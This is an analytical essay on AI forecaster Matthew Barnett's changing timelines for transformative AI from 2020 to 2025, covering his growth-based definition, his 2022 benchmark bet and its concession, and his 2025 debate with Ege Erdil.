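# Matthew Barnett's forecasts of when transformative AI arrives, 2020–2025

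## What Barnett forecast and how he measured it

Matthew Barnett is an AI forecaster who has for several years published estimates of when artificial intelligence will transform the world, which people in the field call "AI timelines". These estimates affect decisions about how soon governments need rules for advanced systems and which safety research is worth starting now. Informed people differ widely in their estimates.

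Barnett's expected date has moved earlier. Around 2021 he expected the transformation at about 2070, and in December 2022 he gave 2047. In March 2025 he thought AI would have the necessary capabilities within 10 to 15 years. That last forecast is for the capabilities rather than the transformation itself, so the three figures don't show that his date for the transformation moved three decades earlier in four years.

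Barnett has a computer science degree from UC Berkeley and became known for forecasts he published mostly on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and on Metaculus, a website that collects and pools predictions. According to the dates on his LessWrong profile, he offered a bet to people who expected AGI soon in April 2022, revised his timelines that December, proposed a new forecasting method in February 2023, and conceded the bet in March 2023. The dates of his jobs are less clear. He worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, and was still speaking as one of its researchers in March 2025. Epoch now lists him as a former employee, and he has moved to Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work.

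### Transformative AI and AGI

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether the change was that big, so in *Updating my AI timelines* (2022), Barnett dated TAI by the first year in which gross world product (GWP, the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year) grows by more than 30%, measured from a prior peak, or by "an event of comparable significance".

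In symbols, year *t* qualifies if

GWP(*t*) > 1.3 × (the highest GWP of any earlier year).

Growth of 30% a year is a very high threshold. At that rate an economy doubles in about 2.6 years, compared with about 23 years at 3%, which is near the recent world average.

Output is compared with its prior peak so that rebounds don't count. Suppose a war cuts world output from 100 to 70, and the next year output recovers to 95. That is 36% growth, but the year does not count because output would have to pass 130, which is 30% above the prewar peak.

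Barnett used the same construction in a question he wrote for Metaculus, which asks for the year when world energy consumption will first exceed 130% of its level in every prior year. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, which covers forecasts by the group Samotsvety, includes praise for the question as a "particularly clean decomposition" of the problem. Energy consumption has the advantage of not needing adjustment for prices.

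The "comparable significance" clause is looser. Barnett did not list what would qualify, which leaves some room for argument about whether TAI has arrived. He presumably wanted to cover outcomes in which AI drastically changes the world without this appearing in growth figures, most obviously human extinction.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a matter of ability: a system about as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks. For a detailed example of such a threshold, take the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* Its criteria, which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces, include:

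- passing a two-hour Turing test in which judges actively try to unmask the machine
- assembling a complicated model car from instructions
- averaging at least 90% on a broad set of questions from many fields of expertise.

For the Turing test and the car, a single demonstration is enough, even if nobody buys the system and no regulator allows it to do anyone's job. In December 2026 the site's forecasters put the date at April 2030, which was not Barnett's own forecast.

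A laboratory's AI could pass a test like this long before the world economy grew by 30% in a year. In the December 2022 post, Barnett wrote that he thought AI could be "highly competent, general, and dangerous" well before it could push growth that high, so his AGI date might be considerably earlier than his TAI date, depending on how AGI is defined.

Other forecasters had already put decades between the two. In August 2020, 14 LessWrong users posted their timelines for human-level AGI in a shared thread. The organisers' summary, *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, gives a combined median of June 2047, weighted by readers' votes. In the discussion below it there is also a Metaculus estimate for when transformative economic *growth* would occur. The median there was 2093, and it then jumped to 2189 within a week. (An estimate that can move by a century in a week is not worth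 much, but the growth date was far later than the AGI date either way.)

The 14 forecasters were predicting different things. One took AGI to mean a system that makes no "silly" mistakes, another used criteria from two Metaculus questions, and a third forecast TAI instead. The organisers warned that they were sharing the combined figures mostly as a curiosity.

Barnett measured AI's arrival by economic growth. One reasonable objection is that economic impact will probably lag behind the most advanced capabilities, which may pose the worst dangers. A reader of his December 2022 post argued that rules against replacing workers could hold back the broad use of AI for years but do little to delay the first system able to cause a catastrophe, so most of the economy might still run on human labour when the catastrophe came. Someone planning for that danger should not treat a growth date as a deadline.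 But the measure is sensible for someone who wants to know when output and daily life will change beyond recognition, and a major advantage is that people can check it.

### Medians, modes and conditions

An uncertain forecaster spreads probability over many years, and any single date summarizes that spread. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The mode is the most likely year. If the spread is symmetrical around one peak, the median and mode are the same.

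In December 2022, Barnett's median for TAI was 2047, about 12 years later than his mode of around 2035. In a comment the following March, where he gave the mode as 2034, he said there was a good chance that nothing major would get in the way and that the human condition would change radically in the 2030s. But many things could delay TAI, which stretched the distribution to the right. It was already 2023, so TAI could arrive only so much earlier than 2035, but there was no limit on how late it could arrive. Reporting his view as "Barnett predicts 2047" is therefore slightly misleading, because he thought 2035 was a more likely year.

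Barnett's 2047 forecast is also unconditional, meaning it allows for regulation, war, other delays and the chance, which he put at 15%, that his whole picture was wrong. In a conditional forecast, which assumes none of these occurs, he was inclined to "weakly bet" on TAI before 2039. A weak bet implies a probability a little over 50%, so his conditional median was 2038 or slightly earlier, close to the 2037 he got from a model he had built. He did not have much confidence in the model but trusted it more than his intuition, which favoured much later dates.

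A rough calculation shows how the two kinds of date fit together. Suppose that in the 15% of cases where Barnett is fundamentally wrong, TAI comes very late or never. To reach a 50% chance overall, the other 85% of cases have to supply all of it:

0.50 / 0.85 ≈ 0.59.

The overall median is then the year by which TAI has arrived in 59% of those other cases, instead of 50%. Coordinated delays and unrelated catastrophes make the median later still. Barnett did not publish the calculation in this form, but it explains how he could give both a date in the late 2030s and a date of 2047 without contradicting himself.

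### The dated forecasts

The 2025 figures below come from an Epoch AI podcast in which Barnett compared his expectations with those of Ege Erdil, a fellow Epoch researcher whose dates were much later. Barnett spoke in years from the time of recording, so the calendar years here are his figures added to the recording date. The two earliest figures come from a March 2023 comment in which he recalled his views over the previous two years.

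| Date stated | What Barnett forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023, recalling about 2021 | AI that would "radically transform the human condition" | About 2070 |
| March 2023, recalling about 2021 | AI that could "score very highly on college exams" | About 2030 |
| December 2022 | TAI, unconditional | 2047 (mode around 2035) |
| December 2022 | TAI if nothing delays progress, from his own model | 2037 |
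| March 2023 | AI that could "score very highly on college exams" | 2025 |
| March 2025 | Economic growth above 5% a year for a couple of years running | 10 to 15 years (2035 to 2040) |
| March 2025 | Economic growth above 30% a year | About 20 years, perhaps slightly more (2045 or a little later) |
| March 2025 | AI capable enough for 30% growth, whether or not the growth follows | 10 to 15 years, perhaps less (2035 to 2040, or sooner) |

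Barnett's timeline depended heavily on the definition of AGI. In March 2023 it was about two years if AGI meant doing very well on college exams, and about 24 years if it meant transforming the human condition. He drew this contrast in reply to a reader who thought that losing the bet obliged him to expect AGI by 2029 at the latest. He said that people often meant something much weaker by AGI than he did, which caused a lot of confusion.

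Of Barnett's 2025 figures, only the one for 30% growth uses the threshold from his 2022 definition, so it is the one to compare with 2047. The match is imperfect because Erdil had asked loosely about growth in either US or world GDP, and Barnett did not repeat the conditions about a prior peak or a comparable event. He also did not say, when he gave the number, how much he had allowed for war or regulation.

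He also warned that a median for 30% growth was "almost maybe misleading". Even if someone built a system as good as humans at everything, and it needed only a modest amount of computing to run, he was only 70 to 80% sure that growth above 30% would follow. For the growth to have a 50% chance of happening by a given year, the capability must therefore have about a 63 to 71% chance of existing by then (0.50 / 0.80 to 0.50 / 0.70). This puts his median date for the growth well after his median date for the capability, even before allowing time for companies to put the systems to work. This is why he put the growth about 20 years away and the capability 10 to 15 years away.

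The record before 2021 is less complete. One entry in the August 2020 thread is very probably Barnett's, because it makes an argument he later made under his own name, that regulation, unreliable systems and the difficulty of automating physical work would slow everything down. The entry dates the arrival of AGI to the first year of radical economic, technological or scientific progress, which is close to his later idea of TAI. It gives a 5% chance by September 2029, 25% by January 2049 and 50% by January 2079, with 39% for the years after 2100. In a later update, the same writer cut that 39% to about 25% and moved the median to around 2060, with a mode of perhaps 2042.

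If the entry is his, his forecast was already changing, and the "about 2070" he recalled in 2023 is a rounded figure roughly midway between the two medians. In the 2025 podcast he remembered starting from the "late 21st century" for 30% growth, which fits 2079 better than 2060. Either way, the 2070 starting point is accurate only to within a decade or so, and so is any measure of how far he moved from it.

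Metaculus and X add little to this because few of Barnett's own dated medians appear on either site. He wrote the energy question, but that doesn't show what he forecast, and the estimate Metaculus displays for any question combines the forecasts of everyone who answered it.

Barnett has also made at least one short-range prediction. In an undated comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said he was "pretty confident" that robots would replace less than 10% of manual labour by 2030, whether or not governments paused AI development by 2027. He was replying to someone who expected robots to replace at least that much even with a pause.

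## The case for a distant date, and the bet that tested it

In 2021, when his median forecast was around 2070, Barnett published a LessWrong essay with three reasons to expect long AI timelines: technologies take decades to spread, people overrate how general recent AI is, and regulation will slow adoption. He thought most forecasts left these out. Even with some fairly optimistic assumptions about computing power, he expected these effects to add a few decades and found it hard to see how transformative AI could arrive within 50 years.

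A critic replied that the same reasoning applies to nearly any technology, including self-driving cars, 3D printing and smartphones, and nobody would forecast that all of those would take 50 years. Someone could also have made the same case about AI 40 years earlier, and only 10 of the 50 years would now be left. The critic agreed that the delays were real but thought they added about 5 years to a forecast. Another reader accepted the points about adoption and regulation and would also have added about 5 years.

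Barnett answered that he was adding evidence other people had neglected, which forecasters could combine with the arguments for earlier dates, and wasn't trying to weigh everything himself. This is a fair defence of the three reasons, but it doesn't support the 50-year figure, because setting a date requires weighing both sides. Most of the dispute was about how long the delays would last, and his reply offered no way to estimate that.

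### Adoption, generality and regulation

Most technologies have taken decades to go from a first working version to wide use, partly because people have to learn to use them and decide to buy them. One objection was that a true AGI would need neither. It could step into an existing job within weeks, as a highly educated immigrant can, or start its own companies without waiting for anyone to adopt it.

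Much valuable work is physical, though, and needs machines as well as software. One reader used telework figures to estimate how much automating the rest would raise productivity. In 2020 Americans teleworked an average of 5.8 days a month, or 29% of about 20 working days. The reader reckoned that if AI took over all of that work in a single year, productivity would rise by 29%, just under the 30% in Barnett's later definition of TAI. The estimate is crude, since cheap AI labour could also do work that nobody pays for today, but 30% growth in one year would still be hard to reach by automating office work alone.

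The comparison with an immigrant also depends on employers trusting the newcomer. Barnett made this his main point when he returned to the discussion two years later. He didn't expect large companies to put an AI in charge just because a language model could act like a chief executive. Tesla's driving software did what people wanted in perhaps 99% of situations, but regulators were still sceptical. People know from long experience how reliable humans are but have little idea how reliable AI is, so he expected them to wait for a long track record even where AI was already better. That seems right for safety-critical work, but less so for the many jobs in which a mistake does little harm.

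Barnett thought people were making the same mistake about language models that many AI scientists had made about chess in the 1950s and 1960s. Those scientists expected that a machine able to play chess well would soon be able to do other tasks too. Barnett could not see how to get any descendant of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to manage a corporation.

Critics pointed out that programmers built chess programs only to win at chess, while developers train language models to pick up knowledge that is useful for many tasks. They also noted that humans can run corporations even though evolution didn't train them to. Barnett replied that it is easy to say a large enough model would do the job. Claude Shannon, a pioneer of computer chess, could have said that enough brute-force search would translate languages, but that wouldn't have shown whether success was near. Barnett added that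 a model with enough intelligence in principle would still have to reliably do what its users wanted.

This argument has held up worst of the three. In 2023 Barnett said he no longer agreed with parts of it and would probably rewrite it completely. By then he thought AI might do something very similar to a chief executive's work within about five years.

His example of regulation was nuclear power, which he thought would cost a fraction of its current price under better rules. A critic objected that AI research is much harder to regulate than deployment. Politicians get upset about algorithms Facebook uses on the public, the critic argued, but they rarely notice what its engineers are testing in an office, and there is little precedent for controlling academic papers and open-source software. This is a good objection to a late date for AGI, but Barnett was forecasting economic change, which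 requires deployment.

Another critic thought competition would force governments to allow AI, because a country that kept it out would lose to countries with much cheaper labour. Someone replied that if competition worked that well, no industry would have harmful overregulation, and that regulators don't bear the costs of their own rules.

The nuclear example is disputed. The same critic noted that reactors from the 1970s, whose construction had already been paid off, still produced power at about $29 per megawatt-hour, compared with as little as $31 for solar. Looser rules could therefore hardly have made nuclear power ten times cheaper than its rivals. But Barnett's point was about the cost of building plants, and regulation may well be the main reason those costs rose. These figures don't show how long regulation would delay AI, and Barnett called this the most uncertain of his three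 reasons. He expected a shorter delay when he later wrote *Updating my AI timelines*.

### The hardware trend

In early 2022 Barnett also criticised the best-known model of AI timelines. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, had set it out in a draft report usually called "biological anchors". She used six comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. These included the computation a person's brain performs during childhood and all the computation evolution performed after the first animals with neurons appeared. Her estimates ran from about 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. She then forecast computing prices, algorithmic progress and spending to estimate when someone could afford the training run, and got a median of about 2052.

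Barnett thought Ajeya Cotra's draft report was the most useful so far on AI timelines. His main complaint, in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, was that Cotra had used single guesses for prices, algorithms and spending, so her uncertainty about them did not widen the final spread of dates. A reader pointed out that a wider spread would raise the chance of TAI by 2030 as well as the chance of a late arrival, so the complaint is not a reason to expect a later date.

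His criticism of the hardware forecast was such a reason. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years for 50 years. Over the previous decade, by one estimate Barnett cited, it had halved only every 3.5 years. Over 50 years the difference is large:

50 / 2.5 = 20 halvings, so computation becomes about 1,000,000 times cheaper

50 / 3.5 ≈ 14.3 halvings, so computation becomes about 20,000 times cheaper.

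At the slower rate, hardware would take 70 years to get as cheap as Cotra expected it to be in 50. Barnett gave a 20% chance that prices would start falling robustly faster within 20 years and keep up that pace for another 30. He therefore thought her hardware milestones were about 80% likely to be too optimistic.

A reader with knowledge of the chip industry gave a further reason for doubt. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every 4 years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. TSMC's Fab 18 cost $17 billion in 2020, when world output was about $85 trillion. If both trends continued, one factory would cost the whole world's output by about 2080. (Factories have also become more productive, which has kept the cost per chip fairly steady.)

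Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, replied in Cold Takes' *Replies to Ancient Tweets* (2022) that Cotra had already run a conservative version with a 3.5-year halving time and hardware efficiency capped at 10,000 times the current level. With other cautious assumptions, that version still gave a 50% chance of TAI by 2100. Karnofsky also expected slower hardware progress to push people to work harder on software.

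Barnett answered that a median of 2100 falls within this century "by the slimmest of margins". He also doubted that algorithms would improve faster when hardware slowed down, because researchers need hardware to test new ideas. But Karnofsky was right on the narrower point that slower hardware alone does not move Cotra's median past 2100.

They also disagreed about how much evidence there was for TAI this century. Barnett cited a report that put the chance of AGI by 2100 at around 20%, based on very general considerations. Someone else in the discussion thought that people who confidently expected TAI by 2100 were multiplying the prior odds by about 6, when the evidence justified a factor of about 2. If the 20% is the starting point, the odds are 1 to 4, and the two factors give:

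6 × (1/4) = 1.5, or a probability of 60%

2 × (1/4) = 0.5, or a probability of 33%.

With a factor of 2, the median falls after 2100. Barnett did not make such a calculation. Karnofsky had dismissed the three reasons in the 2021 essay as things that would delay AI if all else were equal, because nobody had put them into a full forecast. Barnett said he could make a point without a full model, but he conceded that nobody had yet built one from his arguments, so it was uncertain how much they should change the date.

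Few people now think Cotra's dates were too early. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judges her report's premises impressively accurate but its conclusion about 20 years too late. That verdict depends on current forecasts, because TAI has not arrived.

### The bet of April 2022

In April 2022 a LessWrong user wrote that there was a greater than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within 3 to 7 years. The post urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds a lot of AI safety work, to sound the alarm. Barnett thought this was strongly overstated, as did Tamay Besiroglu, later his colleague at Epoch AI. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They listed seven milestones:

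- **MMLU:** a score above 80% in every one of the 57 subjects in this multiple-choice test of knowledge
- **Training compute:** a single training run that uses more than 10^30 FLOP, or that would cost $1 billion at cloud-computing prices
- **MATH:** a score above 90% on this set of competition problems for school students, without a calculator
- **APPS:** correct programs, at the first attempt, for more than 80% of the competition-level problems in this coding test
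- **IMO:** a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- **Dishes:** a robot that loads and empties an ordinary dishwasher in less than 120% of the time a person takes, with an error rate below 1%
- **Driving:** Tesla self-driving software that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

The pair would win if AI met no more than one of these milestones by the deadline. They offered even odds for 1 January 2026, or 3:1 in their favour for 1 January 2030. Tomás B. took the 2026 bet at $500 a side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet and put up $1,500 against their $500, so he could expect to profit only if he was more than 75% confident that AI would meet at least two milestones.

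Several readers thought the offer undermined its own message. Someone who gives a 30% chance to dangerous AI within 7 years can reasonably turn down an even bet on impressive AI within 4. And anyone who thinks these milestones have a 50% chance of falling by 2026 already has quite short timelines. Money is also worth little to someone who expects a catastrophe before the payout. (One suggested fix was for the sceptic to pay up front and get the money back, with a premium, if the world survived.)

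Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so people who thought AGI was close should consider them easy to reach. He said he would be "genuinely baffled" if AGI were imminent while good self-driving cars and dishwashing robots still didn't exist. The original post's author had a good answer, which was that an AI could be extremely capable at writing software but still bad at handling objects.

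When accused of having short timelines himself, Barnett said there was "a huge gap" between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy. AI had been beating benchmarks since 2012, and each time researchers had made harder ones. He and Besiroglu had used benchmarks mostly because people who disagreed about how suddenly AI would change the world could still agree on a test score. He put his chance of losing the 2030 bet above 50%, but took it because the odds were generous.

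### How Barnett came to concede

The first bad news for the pair came within three months. In mid-2022 Google's Minerva model scored above 50% on MATH, where the previous best result had been 6.9%. Barnett cut his chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. At those odds neither bet was worth anything to the pair on average:

2026: 0.50 × $500 − 0.50 × $500 = $0

2030: 0.25 × $1,500 − 0.75 × $500 = $0.

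Barnett said his median for AGI had moved by only a few years, because he had mostly learned that MATH was easy. When he finally downloaded the problems, he found that many needed only routine calculation. The old 6.9% record also came from a version of GPT-2, a small and outdated model. One of the people betting against him thought he had drawn the wrong lesson, because existing models had been better at mathematics than anyone had noticed. They offered him a second bet using a replacement for MATH, and he declined.

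By November 2022 he thought he would probably lose. In a later retrospective he went through the milestones one by one and found "poor reasoning" in almost all of them:

- On MMLU, random guessing already scores 25%, and the trend pointed to more than 90% within a few years. A reader objected that 80% was still hard, since untrained people score about 35%.
- Training compute had been doubling every six months. Another 3.5 years of this, or a 128-fold increase, would easily pass the threshold.
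- About 80% of the MATH problems were routine.
- Programs could pass the APPS tests without being correct, which he had missed.
- Winning IMO gold was perhaps easier than he had believed. He had relied on the opinion of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former contestant.
- Most drivers cover well over 100,000 miles in a lifetime, so he had set the bar for Tesla lower than he intended.

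He still thought he had been right about the dishwashing robot.

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. He didn't think he had lost yet, because although GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, he doubted that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. But he expected to lose anyway, thought any win would come from a technicality, and did not look forward to years of people declaring victory early. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023, and both paid.

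### Which milestones AI met

Some readers have since concluded that all the benchmark and mathematics milestones fell. On the bet's written terms the result was closer.

| Milestone | Met by 1 January 2026? |
|---|---|
| MMLU | Probably not. The best averages passed 90%, but the virology questions have so many wrong answers in their key that good models score well below 80% on them. |
| Training compute | Not on FLOP, by a factor of more than 1,000. The $1 billion test is arguable, because labs rarely publish what they spend on a run. |
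| MATH | Yes. In May 2024 Google reported 91.1% for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised in mathematics, without tools. |
| APPS | Not clearly. The leading labs had moved on to other coding tests. |
| IMO | Yes. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score by solving five of the six problems. |
| Dishes | No. Robots had loaded dishwashers in demonstrations, but not with the speed and error rates the bet required. |
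| Driving | No. Tesla had not published the error rates that the terms called for. |

As of December 2026, AI has not clearly met any of the other five milestones. The two physical ones remain the furthest from being met, which fits Barnett's view that machines would succeed on tests well before they could do most of the economy's work.

The MATH result should probably count, despite one challenge. The bet excluded models that had trained on the test questions, and a reader pointed to research in which models did worse after someone changed the numbers in the problems, a possible sign that they had trained on the originals. But changing the numbers can also make a problem harder, and on a similar test of school arithmetic, the leading models did about as well on new questions as on old ones.

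Two milestones have now been met, enough for Barnett to lose both bets, so he was right to concede. But the outcome was closer than it seemed in March 2023, because the second milestone was met 28 months after he conceded and less than six months before the 2026 deadline.

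## Why he moved to a nearer date, and his 2025 disagreement with Ege Erdil

Barnett had already moved to a nearer date when he conceded the bet. On 5 December 2022, five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he published *Updating my AI timelines*, which listed six reasons for the change.

### The reasons he gave in 2022

The first reason was his experience with ChatGPT. Barnett had expected language models to struggle with long chains of reasoning, in which every step takes some thought and one mistake can ruin the answer. He now thought such reasoning was about as hard as summarising a document or following a plot, which models were already learning to do.

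Barnett didn't think ChatGPT had major new abilities. He had tried earlier GPT-3 models, but he was bad at writing prompts and their replies were often incoherent. ChatGPT mostly showed him abilities he had missed in them. One reader thought the abilities themselves had improved, because an older model often failed at puzzles such as whether a window that broke when two people threw rocks at it would have broken if only one of them had thrown. But when someone retested the older models, they got the window puzzle right, and adding "Let us think" to the prompt was enough to make one of them fail, which supports Barnett's account.

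Another reason was the model he had built, which gave a median of 2037. He had also thought more about AI speeding up AI research. He had underestimated both the gains from larger training runs and the chance that big companies would soon spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training, though he was still unsure whether they would do so within ten years.

Barnett also noticed that almost everyone else was moving to earlier dates, except people who already expected TAI in 5 to 15 years and a few others, such as the economist Robin Hanson. He tried to allow for a bandwagon effect. The shift in other people's views is still probably his weakest reason, because the people who moved had seen the same models he had, and counting their reactions as well as his own partly counts the same evidence twice.

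Finally, he cut the delay he expected from regulation from 20 years to between 3 and 10. A reader doubted that even a worldwide 100% tax on AI chips would cost more than a few months. The reader thought that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) was doubling more than once a year, and such a tax would only halve what a developer could buy. Barnett asked where that growth rate came from. He also had much harsher measures in mind, and gave a chance of more than 10% to controls that cut the largest developers' effective compute by over 99%. If effective compute doubles once a year, the delays are:

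100% tax: log₂(2) = 1 year

99% cut: log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 years.

Barnett didn't do this calculation, but 6.6 years is near the middle of his range. The real delay from a 99% cut could be longer, because researchers with fewer chips would also improve their algorithms more slowly.

### From 2037 to 2047

Barnett's model, which left out delays, had a mode of 2029 and a median of 2037. When he allowed for delays, catastrophes and a 15% chance that he was fundamentally wrong, the mode moved to 2035 and the median to 2047.

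A delay moves the whole curve, so the mode and the median both get later. The 15% mostly adds probability in the far future, which makes the median later but barely affects the mode. Since the mode moved 6 years and the median moved 10, delays probably account for about 6 years of the median's change and doubt about his whole picture for the other 4.

A log-normal curve, a common choice for uncertain waiting times, gives a similar answer. Counting from the start of 2023, the curve has its median at 14 years and its mode at 6 years. The 15% chance of being wrong moves the overall median to the curve's 59th percentile, about 17 years away, in 2040. Adding 6.5 years, the middle of his range for regulation, gives late 2046.

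One reader found it odd that the mode was 12 years away when the median was 24, and guessed that 2040 was more likely than 2035 to be the first year of 30% growth. Barnett agreed that the mode looked "much too near" but said his model's distribution was highly skewed, and he suggested that the reader build one and see. A log-normal curve can certainly have this shape. If σ measures its spread,

mode = median × e^(−σ²)

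12 = 24 × e^(−σ²), so σ² = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

That curve gives a 2.8% chance that transformative AI arrives in 2035 and a 2.6% chance that it arrives in 2040. The curve is so flat near its peak that Barnett and the reader hardly disagreed.

He also attributed his late median to his high bar for TAI. He thought a few very fast-growing countries had reached about 14% growth in a year, but that no country at the technological frontier ever had. A reader predicted that within a year Barnett would move his median at least five years earlier. Barnett replied that he was already allowing for GPT-4, which he expected to be very impressive. His allowance seems to have been about right, because after GPT-4's release in 2023 he still put TAI 20 to 30 years away.

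### How far apart the two forecasters were

By March 2025, Barnett's forecast dates for transformative AI were among the earliest at Epoch AI, and his colleague Ege Erdil's were the latest. In their podcast, they compared their median estimates of the time until economic growth exceeds 5% a year. Erdil's was about 35 years, and Barnett's was 10 to 15.

Barnett's median of about 20 years for 30% growth implies that he was very uncertain about when AI would be capable of causing it. If the capability has a 75% chance of bringing the growth, the middle of his range, that median falls at the 67th percentile of his forecast for the capability. Suppose that growth follows immediately if it follows at all. A log-normal curve with its median at 12.5 years and its 67th percentile at 20 years leaves a 10% chance that the capability arrives within about 3 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than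 50. (If growth lags the capability by a few years, the spread can be narrower.)

Barnett and Erdil both thought most of AI's value would come from doing ordinary work throughout the economy, rather than from the rapid scientific discoveries of a "country of geniuses in a data center", an idea popularised by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Their essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that research takes agency, long-term coherence and the ability to handle images and other media, so an AI able to replace researchers could replace most other workers too.

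They also doubted that thinking alone could speed up AI research much, since researchers need experiments to learn which ideas work. Few people could have worked out in 2010 that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would beat its rivals. This weakens one of Barnett's reasons from 2022, unless AI researchers also get a lot more computing power.

### How many hurdles remain

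Erdil's main worry was agency, by which he meant making a plan, carrying it out and adapting it when something unexpected happens. Barnett agreed that models were bad at this but thought it might be one of the last few hurdles. AI had mastered games such as Go in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s and mathematical reasoning in the mid-2020s. He thought that if only three or four such domains were left, AI might be able to do everything within 10 to 15 years.

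Erdil replied that those successes had taken about nine orders of magnitude of growth in computing power, which is a factor of a billion. That is three orders of magnitude for each domain. He expected only a little more than three by 2030, with slower growth afterwards:

3 orders of magnitude / 3 per domain = 1 more domain.

Barnett conceded that this was "a very good point". He still thought agency could be that next domain and would be very valuable even if nothing else improved. He also suggested that AI's skills might be worth little until it had all of them, so its small economic effect so far didn't show that it lacked many of them. Erdil agreed with that.

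But Erdil expected more hurdles to appear. People used to think an AI would be close to transformative once it could answer common-sense questions about what happens when someone moves an object. Models got much better at those questions, but the economy hardly changed. Erdil thought another major ability would probably arrive by 2030, but he guessed it would not be agency.

Erdil also expected agency to be hard because of an argument drawn from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Evolution never optimised people for chess, and their ability varies enormously. Computers needed about 100,000 times more computation, counting software improvements as added computation, to get from the level of a decent club player to that of a world champion. Almost everyone can assemble furniture or keep track of a plan, which suggests that evolution did optimise those skills and that they will be harder for machines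 to match. Barnett accepted most of this argument.

Counting domains is a weak basis for either side's date, because the count depends on how someone divides them. If image and speech recognition also count, there have been five successes, and each took less than two orders of magnitude. Erdil's own figures would then allow almost two more successes by 2030.

### Whether compute and reinforcement learning will supply agency

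Erdil estimated that a human brain uses about 10^24 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) in learning what an adult knows. The largest AI training runs had already used more than that, so he thought less efficient software, rather than a shortage of computation, now explained why AI was worse than people at many tasks. He gave AI about a 15% chance of matching the brain by 2030. Barnett thought the chance was higher but didn't give a number.

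They were closer on how someone might fix the problem. Erdil thought it more than 80% likely that a trillion tokens (short pieces of text) recording how to make and follow plans could easily be enough to make existing models good agents, but nobody had that data. Barnett suggested first training a model on recordings of people at work, then improving it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Erdil called this probably the most promising approach, though he didn't know how much it would cost.

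Barnett thought the crux of their disagreement was transfer, meaning how much training on some tasks would improve a model's performance on others. Before language models existed, he would have expected far less transfer than they turned out to have. Erdil pointed out that models trained to solve mathematical problems had not started inventing interesting mathematical concepts, even though they had far more mathematical knowledge than any person.

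Barnett and Erdil then started Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu. The company sells AI laboratories simulated workplaces for reinforcement learning. In May, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) called poor transfer "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem" in *How to fully automate software engineering*. They expected richer and more varied training tasks to produce more general agents. This is close to what Barnett had argued on the podcast, but they gave no date. They also thought that full automation of software engineering might come surprisingly late, after AI had taken over much other office work, because engineers also plan, coordinate and deal with vague requests.

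In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil estimated how much more training this would take. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was trained on about 600,000 mathematical problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. Using 1,000 times as much computation in the same way would require about 6,000 years' worth of tasks. They proposed getting many of these tasks by having models copy existing software, since a computer can check whether the copy behaves like the original. They doubted that this would be the last step to automating all labour, because a model would learn little about management or open-ended planning from copying software to a precise specification.

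Mechanize makes money if laboratories believe they lack good training tasks, so the company has a financial stake in the essays. But the doubts expressed in them about full automation don't obviously help the company, and suggest that Barnett had not moved to very short timelines by mid-2025.

### What failures on simple tasks show

Erdil's best examples came from Colin Fraser, who tests language models with small puzzles. In one, a model must find a password in one of several numbered files, and each command costs $1. The instructions say that if a file turns out to be empty, every file with a lower number is empty too. The password must therefore be in the last file, but even models trained to reason opened files at random. In another puzzle there are ten files and the password is worth only $3. A random search takes 5.5 looks on average:

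$3 − 5.5 × $1 = −$2.50.

The best choice is not to play, but the models usually did.

Anthropic's Claude had a similar problem with the game Pokémon Red. It could probably have told a player how to get out of a cave called Mount Moon, but when it played the game, it got stuck there for days. Barnett had seen the same gap when he used Operator, OpenAI's agent for browsing the web. Operator kept rereading the same pages and couldn't find the button to continue unless it said "next". This was one reason he did not expect an economic transformation within five years.

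They disagreed about how long such failures would last. Barnett noted that models kept solving the tests people used to show their weaknesses. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they went from little better than guessing to beating the human experts in about a year. He expected models to solve puzzles like Fraser's within a few years, though he was less sure about their ability to stay coherent over long periods. Erdil thought developers would fix the famous examples, but people would find new ones that were just as easy for a human.

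Barnett said future models would always have some defect, and that critics sometimes searched until they found one. Erdil answered that a person who is bad at one thing can usually still hold a job, but the models of 2025 knew more than almost anyone and still couldn't do most jobs. Erdil's argument is the better one about those models, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly models would improve.

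### Whether to "update all the way"

Barnett asked whether Erdil had made any significant move to later dates in the past three years. He said that if all of Erdil's revisions had gone the same way, perhaps Erdil should "update all the way" and join him. The idea is that someone who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. Erdil said he had not revised his forecast often enough to suspect a bias.

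A run of revisions in one direction doesn't prove a mistake. When a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, one in five of them happens, and for those the forecaster's probability has to climb from 20% to 100%. An argument from such revisions would also apply to Barnett, whose own dates had been getting earlier since about 2020, and he gave no reason why Erdil should stop at Barnett's date rather than move to an even earlier one.

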